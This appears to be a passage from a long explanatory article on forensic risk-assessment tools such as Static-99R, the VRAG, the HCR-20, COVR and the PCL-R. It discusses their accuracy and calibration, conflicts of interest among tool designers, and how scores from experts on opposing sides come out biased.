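Daniel, another invented prisoner, is 37 and is about to be released after serving a sentence for sexually assaulting a woman he had never met. He gets one point because she was not a relative and another because she was a stranger. He gets a third for an earlier conviction for a sexual offence and a fourth because he has never lived with a partner for two years. He scores 0 for his age and for the other five items, which cover male victims, offences without physical contact, other violence in the current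 case, other violence before it, and the number of times courts have sentenced him.

Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators’ Workbook*, give two sets of rates for a score of 4.

| Comparison group | New sexual offence within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine samples | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| High-risk, high-need samples | 17.3% | 27.3% | 32.2% |

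The workbook's label for a score of 4 is "above average risk". The label is accurate as a ranking, since about 74% of men score lower. But a parole board that saw only the label might not guess that, on the routine figures, about 91 in 100 men with this score have no recorded sexual offence in the next five years.

The choice of comparison group nearly doubles Daniel's estimate. The routine samples are close to a random selection of men in a prison or probation system, while the other group is made up of men the authorities had already singled out as needing more treatment or control. An assessor must judge which group Daniel resembles, so some discretion remains even with a fixed list of points.

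### Formula or guided judgment

The HCR-20 has ten historical factors, five clinical factors and five risk management factors. Its developers drew them from the research literature and clinical experience, not from the outcomes of one group of patients, and did not supply weights or a table of reoffending rates. Unlike the VRAG, the HCR-20 includes factors that can change, so Mark's sobriety would count.

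The VRAG's developers argued in a 1998 book that formulas should replace clinical judgment completely. They thought judgment was too poor to improve a good score and would probably make it less accurate, and most later research on overrides suggests that it does. Stephen Hart, one of the HCR-20's developers, objected that actuarial methods tend to ignore how individuals differ. Defenders of guided judgment add that assessments are meant to prevent violence, and that a probation officer can't tell from a total of 4 what to do about Mark's drinking.

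Yang, Wong and Coid (2010), in *The efficacy of violence prediction*, compared nine common tools, some actuarial and some designed to guide professional judgment. They used 28 reports that had each tried more than one tool, which removes many of the differences between samples. The tools predicted violence about equally well, whereas advocates of formulas would expect the actuarial ones to rank people better. Yang and colleagues called the tools "essentially interchangeable" and advised choosing one for its other uses.

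Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, also found no evidence that accuracy depended on the type of tool. For the guided tools, they used the risk levels that assessors had assigned, so their comparison covers the assessors' final judgments and not just total scores. Their samples differed widely, so they could still have missed a small advantage for either type of tool.

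Guided judgment did better here than the formula's advocates would have predicted, but this result doesn't support relying on unguided experts, who usually do worse than tools. The formula still has one potential advantage, because a VRAG score comes with a reoffending rate and an HCR-20 rating of "moderate" does not, but this helps only if the rate is accurate.

### How accurate the tools are

Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples containing about 24,800 people from 13 countries, using only studies that tested a tool on new people. The tools designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. A median of 41% of the people they rated as moderate or high risk went on to be violent, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

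The 41% is sometimes quoted as the rate for "high-risk" people, but it also covers the moderate group, so it is probably lower than the rate for the high-risk group alone. Combining the two groups also means flagging most people. The tools flagged 92% of those who became violent, but also 64% of those who did not. In a group of 100 people with the 32% rate of violence typical of these samples, the outcome would be roughly as follows.

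| | Violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high risk | 29 | 44 |
| Rated low risk | 3 | 24 |

The tools are therefore better at finding people who are safe to release than at finding people who are dangerous. Fazel and colleagues calculated that a hospital could discharge ten low-rated people before one of them was violent, but would have to detain about two higher-rated people to prevent one violent offence. They thought the tools could inform treatment but should not decide detention or release on their own. Other kinds of tool did no better overall. According to the National Elf Service's summary of the review, *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*, 23% of people flagged by tools for sexual offending went on to commit a sexual offence, and 52% of those flagged by tools for any offending went on to offend.

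Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, looked only at patients discharged from secure hospitals. They found 50 studies of 36 tools and pooled results from the larger, independent studies.

| Tool | Pooled AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten historical items of the HCR-20 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
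| HCR-20, second version | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The formula and the guided list again performed about equally well. The HCR-20's historical items predicted at least as well without the ten changeable items as with them, although the intervals overlap and only three studies tested the historical items separately. The changeable items may still help staff plan treatment, but these figures don't show that they improve a forecast made at discharge.

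Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how the researchers analysed their data. Only one study reported calibration, the match between predicted and actual reoffending rates.

### Studies by a tool's own designers

The people who design a tool often test it as well, and they report better results than independent researchers do. Across 104 samples covering 30,165 people, studies co-written by a tool's designers had a diagnostic odds ratio of 6.2, compared with 3.1 in independent studies. This ratio divides the odds of being flagged among people who offended by the odds among people who did not, so a higher ratio means the tool better distinguished the two groups. None of the 25 studies co-written by a designer or translator disclosed that role as a conflict of interest.

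Designers of actuarial tools can gain from good results through manuals, training courses and expert witness fees. They may also train their assessors better and follow the manual more closely. If so, their results show how a tool performs under ideal conditions, and independent studies are a better guide to everyday use. Harris, Rice and Quinsey reanalysed the research on their own tools and found no gap between designers' results and independent ones, but they reported no statistical test of the difference.

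Most people in this field have a stake in the results. Karl Hanson, whose 2009 meta-analysis found that actuarial tools predicted better than experts, helped create Static-99. Seena Fazel co-wrote the 2012 and 2023 reviews and helped develop a newer set of tools at Oxford. The only study in the 2023 review with calibration figures tested one of those tools, FoVOx. The figures in these reviews may still be sound, but a court considering a tool should ask who produced the evidence for it.

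### When the published rates are wrong

Rossegger and colleagues tried to repeat the original VRAG study as closely as possible in the Swiss canton of Zurich. They scored 206 men who had committed violent or sexual offences and followed each for seven years in the community.

| VRAG band | Score | Violent again, Ontario | Violent again, Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or below | 0% | No men |
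| 2 | −21 to −15 | 8% | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 12% | 0% (0 of 22) |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 17% | 10% (4 of 41) |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | 35% | 15% (6 of 41) |
| 6 | 7 to 13 | 44% | 19% (8 of 43) |
| 7 | 14 to 20 | 55% | 32% (11 of 34) |
| 8 | 21 to 27 | 76% | 50% (4 of 8) |
| 9 | 28 or above | 100% | 43% (3 of 7) |

The AUC was 0.72, so the tool ranked the Zurich men about as well as it ranks people elsewhere. But the Ontario rates would have predicted about 75 violent men, and only 37 had violence on record. Part of the gap may arise because Swiss criminal records list a charge only while the investigation lasts. Courts had also ordered therapy for nearly two-thirds of the men, which may have prevented some violence. A Zurich judge relying on the manual would still have badly overestimated the risk of a man like Mark, whose band had a rate of 15%, not 35%.

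Rossegger and colleagues also list the results of eight earlier follow-ups. With Zurich included, the rate in Mark's band ranged from 6% to 42%. The two highest figures came from studies led by Harris, and the other seven were below the published 35%. The follow-ups lasted one to about seven years and some counted only convictions, so the designers' involvement can't explain the whole spread.

The revised version, the VRAG-R, has the same fault. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, scored 478 people whom courts in Alberta had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The VRAG-R ranked them well by risk but substantially overestimated how many would be violent. About half of the men in the tool's original sample had received the same verdict, so similar legal status was not enough to make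 the predicted rates accurate. The researchers note that such patients tend to be lower-risk than prisoners and that review boards may have chosen well whom to release and how to supervise them. They still support using the VRAG-R, but only alongside other measures.

For some groups, the tools may not even rank people accurately by risk. Tennessee tells its assessors not to give women a VRAG risk category, because research has not supported the tool's accuracy for them. Tools may also predict less well for patients with personality disorders or drug dependence than for those with major mental illness, according to *Predicting future violence among individuals with psychopathy*.

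Rates can also go out of date. A score of 3 on the original Static-99 norms meant a 12% chance of a new sexual offence within five years, but on the current routine norms for Static-99R it means 6.5%. The developers updated the rates because recorded sexual reoffending had fallen since the first samples, and they changed the points for age because the original had overestimated the risk of older men. If Daniel were 60, his score would be 1 and his five-year estimate 3.2%.

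When Seung Lee and Karl Hanson updated the five-year norms in 2021, they combined 12 routine samples totalling 7,224 men. *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R* reports that the overall reoffending rate varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but the increase in risk from one score to the next did not. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that Daniel is a higher risk than a man who scores 2, but much less confident in the 9.2% figure.

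### Newer tools and machine learning

The Oxford group has responded to these problems by using larger samples, publishing calibration figures and giving a probability instead of a label. *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences* (Yu, Molero and colleagues, 2022) describes OxRIS, a set of free online calculators built from the records of 16,231 men in Sweden, a sample about 26 times the size of the VRAG's. The calculator for violent reoffending needs no interview because it uses nine facts that Swedish authorities already record, including age, unemployment, earlier convictions and drug or alcohol disorders.

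OxRIS had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 for violent reoffending, and its predicted totals were 3% to 17% too high. For sexual reoffending alone, which is rarer, the AUC was 0.67, no better than the older tools. Yu and colleagues tested OxRIS on men from other parts of Sweden, who lived under the same laws and whose convictions went into the same register, so the test was easier than one in a new country. OxRec, another Oxford tool built on Swedish data, badly underestimated reoffending in England until researchers adjusted it.

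More complex mathematics has added little. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Using records of 17,542 releases, they compared how well a simple point score and boosted trees predicted who would be back in prison for a new offence within five years. Boosted trees are a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, developed from the kind of classification trees used in the MacArthur study of discharged patients.

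Each model's accuracy was measured as the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders it classified correctly. On 1,881 people released in 2019, the point score reached 70.0% and the boosted trees 70.7%. The existing RisCanvi model reached 55.3% and missed 84% of those who reoffended. It did poorly partly because its cut-off flagged very few people, but the new models also had about ten times as much data to learn from. In Catalonia, better records and a better cut-off improved accuracy far more than a more complicated formula did.

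### Equally accurate models that disagree

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, which is one of its main advantages over an expert. But researchers can often build many formulas that are about equally accurate, and the data don't determine which one a prison should adopt. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point scores for the Catalan prisoners. The scores all had nearly the same accuracy and similar differences in error rates between men and women, younger and older people, and Spaniards and foreigners, but their weights varied widely.

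For roughly 70% of the people released in 2019, all 78 models made the same prediction about whether the person would return to prison. Most of the cases on which the models differed were close to the cut-off. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random prisoner 91% of the time, which is far better than the agreement between magistrates in Texas. A prisoner on whom the models differed could still reasonably complain that his label depended on which formula the prison chose.

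Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a single point score, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28% and raised overall accuracy from 65% to 71%, but it also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Raising the cut-off would produce much of the same effect. The cut-off was probably too low, because the training data included recent reoffenders but not recently released prisoners who had not reoffended.

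Among the 1,881 people, the lowest-score rule would give about 200 fewer false alarms but miss about 75 more reoffenders, so it is better if a miss is less than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that trade-off for a theft, but few would for a rape or a killing.

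## The MacArthur study of discharged psychiatric patients

The VRAG's designers worked from old hospital files, gave points for each fact, and counted only violence that had led to a charge. Monahan and Steadman thought such research had too few risk factors, weak measures of violence, narrow samples and poor coordination between researchers. They joined a team, funded by the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, that designed a large study to correct these faults. In *The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study*, Heilbrun and Witte (1999) considered this the best study yet of violence and mental disorder.

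### Who took part and how the team counted violence

Between 1992 and 1995, the researchers recruited patients from acute wards in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. According to *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*, the study's guide to its records, the patients were 18 to 40 years old and none had been admitted through the criminal courts. The team approached them an average of 4.5 days after admission and excluded anyone who had been in hospital for 21 days.

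*Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk* (Monahan, Steadman and colleagues, 2000) reports that the researchers approached 1,695 patients, and 29% refused. They interviewed 1,136 in hospital and followed 939 of them (55% of those approached) through the first 20 weeks after discharge. Depression was the main diagnosis for 42% of the 939, alcohol or drug problems for 22% and schizophrenia for 17%.

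The team measured 134 risk factors while the patients were in hospital. These included personal characteristics such as age and anger, history such as arrests and childhood abuse, symptoms and diagnosis, and circumstances such as homelessness and social contacts.

Interviewers then questioned each patient and someone who knew the patient well, most often a relative, every ten weeks for a year. They also collected arrest and hospital records. They counted an act as violent if it injured someone, was a sexual assault, or involved using a weapon or making a threat with one in hand. They put hitting someone without causing injury in a separate category. Official records alone showed violence by 4.5% of patients over the year, but all the sources together showed it for 27.5%.

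Violence was most common in the first 20 weeks, when 176 of the 939 patients (18.7%) committed at least one violent act. The researchers built their prediction tool on data from this period.

### Which patients were violent

The table shows how some of the risk factors correlated with violence in those 20 weeks. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means patients with the factor were violent less often than those without it.

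| Risk factor | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|
| High score on a short version of the Psychopathy Checklist | 0.26 |
| Seriousness of past arrests | 0.25 |
| Alcohol or drug diagnosis | 0.18 |
| Angry behaviour | 0.16 |
| Recent violence | 0.14 |
| Serious abuse in childhood | 0.14 |
| Violent fantasies | 0.13 |
| Being male | 0.08 |
| Hearing voices that give commands | 0.06 |
| Any delusions | −0.06 |
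| Schizophrenia | −0.12 |
| Major mental disorder without substance abuse | −0.19 |

None of these factors predicts violence well alone. The strongest ones, a high psychopathy score and serious past arrests, would probably also predict violence among people with no mental illness. The 0.25 correlation for past arrests is based on what patients told the interviewers. Official records of arrests for crimes against people had a correlation of only 0.13, but that measure was cruder because it recorded only whether a patient had such an arrest.

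Patients with delusions that others meant them harm or were controlling their minds were violent slightly less often than other patients (−0.10), contrary to a common fear. But the comparison is with other psychiatric patients, many of whom abused alcohol or drugs, so the negative figure for schizophrenia does not mean that people with schizophrenia are less violent than the general public.

A weak correlation between psychosis and violence across patients also doesn't show whether psychosis triggers particular attacks. *Psychosis Seldom Leads to Violent Acts* (Psychiatric News, 2015) describes a study of this question by the psychologist Jennifer Skeem and her colleagues. They used records and interviews of 100 patients who had each been involved in at least two violent incidents. Even in this unusually violent group, psychosis seldom came immediately before the violence.

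### Patients and their neighbours

The team interviewed 519 Pittsburgh residents to find out whether the discharged patients were more violent than other people living in similar conditions. It chose the residents from the same census tracts as the patients, in the same proportions, and asked them and people who knew them about the past ten weeks.

According to Heilbrun and Witte's summary of the results, patients without symptoms of substance abuse were no more violent than neighbours without them. These symptoms were associated with more violence in both groups, but patients had them more often. Patients who had them were also more violent than neighbours who had them, especially soon after discharge.

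The researchers interviewed the neighbours only once, which weakens this comparison. The patients' violence fell over the year, except among those who did not abuse substances. Without repeated interviews, nobody can tell whether the neighbours' violence also varied.

People often quote the Pittsburgh result as proof that discharged psychiatric patients are no more dangerous than anyone else. The psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey and the lawyer Jonathan Stanley, who campaign for wider use of compulsory treatment, sent *Psychiatric Services* a manuscript challenging some of the study's conclusions. The editors persuaded them to include the researchers' replies, and published the exchange in 2008 as a debate by Torrey, Stanley and colleagues.

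The sample may have left out some of the patients most likely to be violent, because the researchers excluded patients with longer stays and 29% of the people they approached refused. They had foreseen this problem and collected hospital-chart information on about 1,000 eligible patients at each site who did not take part. The charts could show whether these patients had different diagnoses or histories, but not how they behaved after discharge.

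The researchers compared patients with people from the same districts to separate the effect of mental disorder from the effect of where people live. The comparison suits that purpose, but it can't show how patients compare with the country as a whole. If many patients lived in districts with a lot of violence, they would have had to be more violent to stand out from their neighbours than from the general population.

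The patients had also just received hospital treatment. If treatment had reduced their violence, the results would be weak evidence about people with untreated psychosis. Monahan and colleagues describe their work as a study of people hospitalised for mental disorders, not of everyone with a mental disorder. The popular version of the finding also omits the condition about substance abuse, and it is false without that condition.

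### Building the classification tree

Most actuarial tools use the same questions for everyone and add up points. In *A classification tree approach* (2000), the MacArthur team proposed a tree in which each answer determines the next question, so a fact can matter for some patients and not for others. For example, schizophrenia always lowers a VRAG score by the same number of points, but in a tree it may affect the forecast only for people with a certain criminal history.

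The first tree used all 134 factors, including the psychopathy score, which takes a trained clinician over an hour to obtain. For a more practical version, Monahan and colleagues dropped this score and 27 other factors that hospital staff would struggle to collect. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80.

They built the practical tree in four steps:

1. A computer program tested each of the remaining 106 factors and picked the one most clearly related to violence, which was the seriousness of past arrests.
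2. It divided the patients according to that factor, then searched for the best factor within each part. It went on dividing until no factor made a statistically significant difference or a group would have had fewer than 50 people.
3. The researchers labelled a group high risk if its rate of violence was more than twice the rate for the whole sample, and low risk if it was less than half. Steadman gives the overall rate as 18.6%, so the cut-offs were about 37% and 9%.
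4. They pooled everyone whose group fell between the cut-offs and ran the program again on those people alone.

The team called it an iterative classification tree because of the repetition in the last step. The first round classified 429 of the 939 patients as high or low risk. The second classified 167 of the remaining 510, and the third classified 86 of the remaining 343. A fourth round would have classified no one else, so the tree classified 682 patients (72.6%) and left 257 unclassified.

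Carl, an invented patient with schizophrenia, is about to leave hospital. The clinician first asks about his arrests, and he mentions one for a violent crime. She then asks whether he has recently imagined hurting anyone, and he says no. Next she checks his diagnosis, and because it is schizophrenia, he goes into a low-risk group in which 7% of patients were violent. If he had admitted to violent fantasies, he would have gone into a high-risk group in which 53% were violent, and the tree would not have used his diagnosis.

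| Category | Patients | Violent within 20 weeks | Rate | Rates of the groups within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 204 | 92 | 45% | 53%, 42%, 39% |
| Unclassified | 257 | 62 | 24% | 34%, 28%, 19%, 11% |
| Low risk | 478 | 22 | 5% | 7%, 7%, 5%, 3% |

The low-risk label is the more useful one, since 95% of the patients who received it were not violent. More than half of the patients labeled high-risk were not violent, and that group included only 92 of the 176 patients who were violent.

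Steadman's team deliberately left a quarter of the patients unclassified. They agreed with the psychologist Saleem Shah that a tool meant to classify everyone would have modest success at best. Their approach is more honest than giving every patient a confident label, but a doctor still has to decide whether to discharge the people in this middle category, which included 62 of the 176 violent patients.

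### From one tree to ten

A program that searches 106 factors for the best predictor will find some that fit only by chance. Even if none were related to violence, about five would pass a 5% significance test. The usual safeguard is to build the tree on some of the patients and test it on the others, but Monahan and colleagues thought this would waste data. Instead, they drew 1,000 random samples from the same 939 patients to see how much each group's rate of violence varied. For the group with a rate of 53%, the range was 41% to 64%. Resampling shows how uncertain each rate is, but it doesn't test how well the tree predicts violence in new patients.

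To rely less on chance patterns, the team built nine more trees, each starting from a different factor, such as age, sex, anger, violent fantasies or a diagnosis of drug abuse. Each of the ten trees adds 1 to a patient's score if it puts them at high risk, subtracts 1 if it puts them at low risk and otherwise leaves the score unchanged.

The totals run from −10 to +10, and the researchers divided them into five classes. In the original data, the rates of violence in these classes were 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76%. Using ten trees by hand would be slow, so the team put them into a computer program, the Classification of Violence Risk (COVR), which guides the interviewer through the questions in about ten minutes.

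### Tests on new patients

The developers tested COVR in 2002 and 2003 on newly admitted patients in Worcester and the Philadelphia area. The program classified 36% of 700 patients as low risk, 55% as average risk and 9% as high risk. The hospital staff did not know these results. The researchers tried to follow all of the high-risk patients and a random sample of those at low risk.

| Category | Patients followed | Expected to be violent | Violent, original definition | Violent, wider definition |
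|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 102 | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| High risk | 55 | 64% | 35% | 49% |

The gap between the two categories was 26 percentage points, compared with an expected 63. With 55 patients, an observed rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 23% to 48%, well below the expected 64%, so the small number of patients can't explain the difference.

The researchers adopted the wider definition after noticing that some high-risk patients they had counted as nonviolent appeared to have been violent. One had a fistfight on the hospital grounds minutes after his discharge, but did not know whether he had injured the other man. The new definition also covered violence in hospital or jail and violence shortly after the 20 weeks. It added eight violent patients, all in the high-risk category. Counting the fistfight seems reasonable, but changing the definition after seeing the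 results favours the tool, as the developers acknowledged. The 35% figure is therefore the better test of their original forecast.

They nevertheless advised clinicians to keep using the original rates, because those came from many more patients and the new test had left out everyone at average risk. But a tool tends to look more accurate on the people used to build it, even when the sample is large. A clinician who tells a court that 76% of patients in the top class will be violent is probably overstating the danger.

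Results elsewhere have been mixed. A British study of general psychiatric patients found that COVR did not significantly predict violence in the 20 weeks after discharge. In Sweden it reached an AUC of 0.77, but the estimate was imprecise because so few patients were in the highest risk class. *Violent Behavior and Gender of Swedish Psychiatric Patients* followed 331 people discharged from two Stockholm hospitals to examine COVR's accuracy and the risk factors for violence.

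The first independent test of COVR was in four medium-security units in the United Kingdom. *Assessing Risk of Future Violence Among Forensic Psychiatric Inpatients* reports that researchers scored 52 patients on both COVR and the VRAG, then read six months of nursing notes. COVR predicted physical aggression about as well as the VRAG and took around 15 minutes to complete, compared with three hours for the VRAG. The VRAG was better at predicting damage to property. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the tools in predicting assaults.

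COVR is quick partly because it relies on patients' own answers, and patients in secure units have good reason to seem low risk. Its manual recommends confronting a patient whose answers contradict the file, and leaving the item blank if the contradiction can't be resolved. The British researchers found that they would have lost many assessments this way, so they asked the clinician to judge which version was true. On the single tree, Carl could have moved from the 53% group to the 7% group by denying his fantasies. One false answer matters less with ten trees, but a patient who conceals his fantasies, anger and past violence could still lower his score considerably.

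## Psychopathy scores as a measure of dangerousness

The score on the Psychopathy Checklist was the strongest single risk factor in the MacArthur study and is the most heavily weighted item in the VRAG. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare created the full version, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), to measure a personality disorder, but courts and prisons also use it to judge how dangerous someone is. Researchers disagree about whether it predicts violence because it detects a dangerous personality or because it sums up past misconduct.

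### The twenty items

The assessor interviews the person, reads the files and rates 20 items based on the person's whole life. Each item scores 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. Eighteen items fall into two factors, each with two facets. The other two, promiscuity and many short marriages, count only towards the total.

| Factor | Facet | Examples |
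|---|---|---|
| Personality (Factor 1) | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, lying, inflated self-worth |
| | Affective | Callousness, lack of remorse |
| Conduct (Factor 2) | Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility |
| | Antisocial | Juvenile delinquency, varied offending, failure on conditional release |

The two kinds of item require different evidence. An assessor can check Mark's file for his assault at 16, but her rating of his remorse depends on whether she believes what he says about the man whose jaw he broke.

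Assessors often describe anyone who scores at least 30 as a psychopath. The psychologists David DeMatteo, Stephen Hart and 11 colleagues call this threshold arbitrary in a 2020 statement, which a condemned man's lawyers later filed with Tarrant County District Court's *Order Setting Execution Date* (2021). Most research suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, and people above the threshold differ widely. Researchers who have only files sometimes use 25, because high scorers tend to get slightly lower totals without an interview (*The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*).

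### Personality or past conduct

In most research, the conduct items predict better than the personality items. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) summarises meta-analyses by Walters and by Leistico and colleagues on behaviour in prisons and hospitals. *Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that followed 153 men in Argentina for about three and a half years after their release.

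| Research | Outcome | Measure | Personality items | Conduct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | Violence in institutions | Correlation | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Walters | General adjustment in institutions | Correlation | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Leistico and colleagues | General problems in institutions | Difference in standard deviations | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Argentinian study | Violent reoffending | AUC of each facet | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.64 |

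These results suggest that the checklist predicts violence mainly because it records what people have already done. If so, a criminal record alone should predict violence about as well, and the personality items should add little.

The evidence largely fits both expectations. In the MacArthur study, the seriousness of past arrests was almost as strongly related to violence as the psychopathy score. Schmid and colleagues cite a study in which the other three facets lost predictive value once researchers included the antisocial facet. *Violent Recidivism* (Nilsson, Wallinius and colleagues, 2011) followed 99 Swedish offenders for about five years. PCL-R scores were moderately associated with new violent convictions, but when the researchers combined the risk factors, only age at first conviction and substance abuse in the family remained significant. However, only 20 of the offenders were convicted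 of violence again, too few to separate closely related factors with confidence.

Rating error explains very little of the gap between the personality and conduct items in their correlations with violence, judging by rater agreement in one Finnish study. Assessors agree less about remorse than about convictions, which could make the personality items look weaker than they are. In the Finnish study, *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, trained raters scored the same 20 reports, and their agreement was 0.735 for the personality items and 0.920 for the conduct items. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the agreement estimates what it would be without rating error. This correction would raise Walters's correlations for violence from 0.12 to 0.14 for personality and from 0.22 to 0.23 for conduct.

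The main contrary evidence comes from Olver and colleagues, including Hare, who analysed disciplinary reports on 385 men in a maximum-security prison. In a model that also accounted for age, time in the prison, earlier violence and childhood conduct problems, the personality items predicted disciplinary reports and the conduct items did not. The team thought this unsurprising in such an antisocial group. Another likely reason is that the conduct items overlap heavily with earlier violence and childhood problems, so they had little to add. The result still suggests that personality ratings can add something to a record of past conduct.

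Psychopathy scores may be most useful for predicting particular kinds of violence. Schmid and colleagues cite research linking the interpersonal facet to instrumental violence, which people use to get something, and the lifestyle facet to violent reactions to provocation. In their own study of 114 prisoners in Mexico City, the interpersonal, lifestyle and antisocial facets all predicted violence over the next three months. The affective facet, which includes traits that sound dangerous, such as callousness and lack of remorse, did not. The checklist's predictive power therefore comes mostly from conduct and less from personality.

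The psychologists Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke wrote a critique claiming that Hare treated criminal behaviour as an essential part of psychopathy, which would make it partly circular to say that psychopathy causes crime. Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, says the critique appeared only after years of delay, reportedly because Hare's lawyers had threatened to sue for libel. In The Georgia Straight's *UBC psychopathy expert Robert Hare responds to academic criticism over lawsuit threat*, Hare denied that he considered criminal behaviour essential to psychopathy and said he had threatened to sue only after trying to resolve the matter through discussion. His definition doesn't settle how the checklist predicts violence, since a scale can measure a personality disorder and still predict violence mainly through its conduct items.

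### How closely assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people assessed. The rest comes from the assessors and chance. Hare's manual reports a value of 0.86 for a single rating of male prisoners in research.

Agreement between experts is often much lower in court. DeMatteo and colleagues searched American sexually violent predator cases and found 29 in which two experts had scored the same person. The intraclass correlation was 0.58. A survey of 102 Canadian criminal cases found 0.59.

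With agreement of 0.60, the standard error of a score is √(1 − 0.60), or 0.63 standard deviations. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.24 standard deviations, in each direction. For someone with an average score, that range runs from the 11th to the 89th percentile of the prison population.

Quintin Jones's two scores were almost exactly that far apart. In 2001 a Texas jury convicted him of beating his great-aunt to death. At the sentencing hearing, one expert gave him 31 points, about the 88th percentile of male prisoners, and told the jury he was a psychopath. Another expert gave him 9.5, between the 8th and 9th percentiles. The jury decided he would be dangerous in future, and the court sentenced him to death.

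Olver and colleagues think the critics picked out the worst results. They combined 15 studies of assessments in real cases and found average agreement of 0.70, with 0.83 in Canada, 0.67 in Europe and 0.65 in the United States. Hare, Olver and colleagues (2020), in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, add that the Canadian figure rises to 0.87 without one unusual study. These results show that assessors can agree well outside research. But agreement was lowest in the United States, where the scores have been used in death-penalty trials.

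Some of the disagreement comes from the habits of individual assessors. In an affidavit for Jones's lawyers, the psychologist John Edens cites an estimate that more than 30% of the variation in scores in contested cases reflects who did the assessment. Edens wrongly restates this as about a third of any given score. The estimate describes differences between people's scores, so it can't be used to attribute ten of a man's 30 points to the assessor.

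Training may reduce the problem. Olver and colleagues describe a study of 14 Texas assessors, three of whom had no formal training. Differences between assessors accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and the figure fell to 20% among those taught by an authorised trainer. But Edens cites a study, co-written by Hare, in which 280 people who had just completed Hare's own training programme agreed poorly on the personality items. The researchers concluded that the scores did not meet the recommended standard for criminal cases.

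### Experts hired by opposing sides

In 2008 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues compared the psychopathy scores that opposing experts gave the same men in 23 Texas sexually violent predator cases. The state's experts scored the men about one standard deviation higher than the defence's experts did. In 14 cases the scores were more than six points apart, and the state's expert gave the higher score in all 14.

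DeMatteo and colleagues say that chance should produce a gap of more than six points in fewer than 5% of cases, because the standard error of a score is about three points. The correct figure is about 16%, because both scores contain error. Even so, the gap was that large in 14 of 23 cases (61%), and chance would not make the state's expert give the higher score every time.

Real cases can't show what causes the gap between opposing experts' scores. Lawyers may look for experts who already tend to score high or low, and cases in which the experts agree may never reach trial. To rule out these explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

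The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experienced practitioners a free two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders if they agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, each practitioner spent 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to lead either a public defender service or a special prosecution unit. The researchers had assigned the side at random. Every practitioner then scored the same four files, which ranged from low to high risk, on the PCL-R and Static-99R.

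For three of the four files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher PCL-R scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

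For each file, more than 20% of the pairs of scores were over six points apart. In most of these pairs, the prosecution expert gave the higher score. That pattern is better evidence of bias than the number of large gaps, which is not much more than the 16% that rating error alone would produce.

The experiment shows that working for one side can alone shift an expert's score. The difference was smaller than in the Texas cases, as one would expect if lawyers also choose experts who tend to favor their side. But a real expert may work with the same lawyers for months, which could strengthen the bias. Not every expert in the experiment showed it, and those who did may not have noticed. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the forensic psychologist Randy Otto describes his colleagues' attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me".

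Palo Alto University reports that the effect was stronger for the PCL-R than for Static-99R, and warns that a biased PCL-R score also distorts any tool that includes it, such as the VRAG. The difference makes sense, since remorse, which the PCL-R scores, is more open to interpretation than age, which Static-99R scores. But a fixed scoring rule does not always prevent bias. In a study of real cases cited by Olver and colleagues, opposing experts differed by 0.78 standard deviations on the PCL-R, 0.34 on Static-99 and 0.85 on an actuarial tool from Minnesota.

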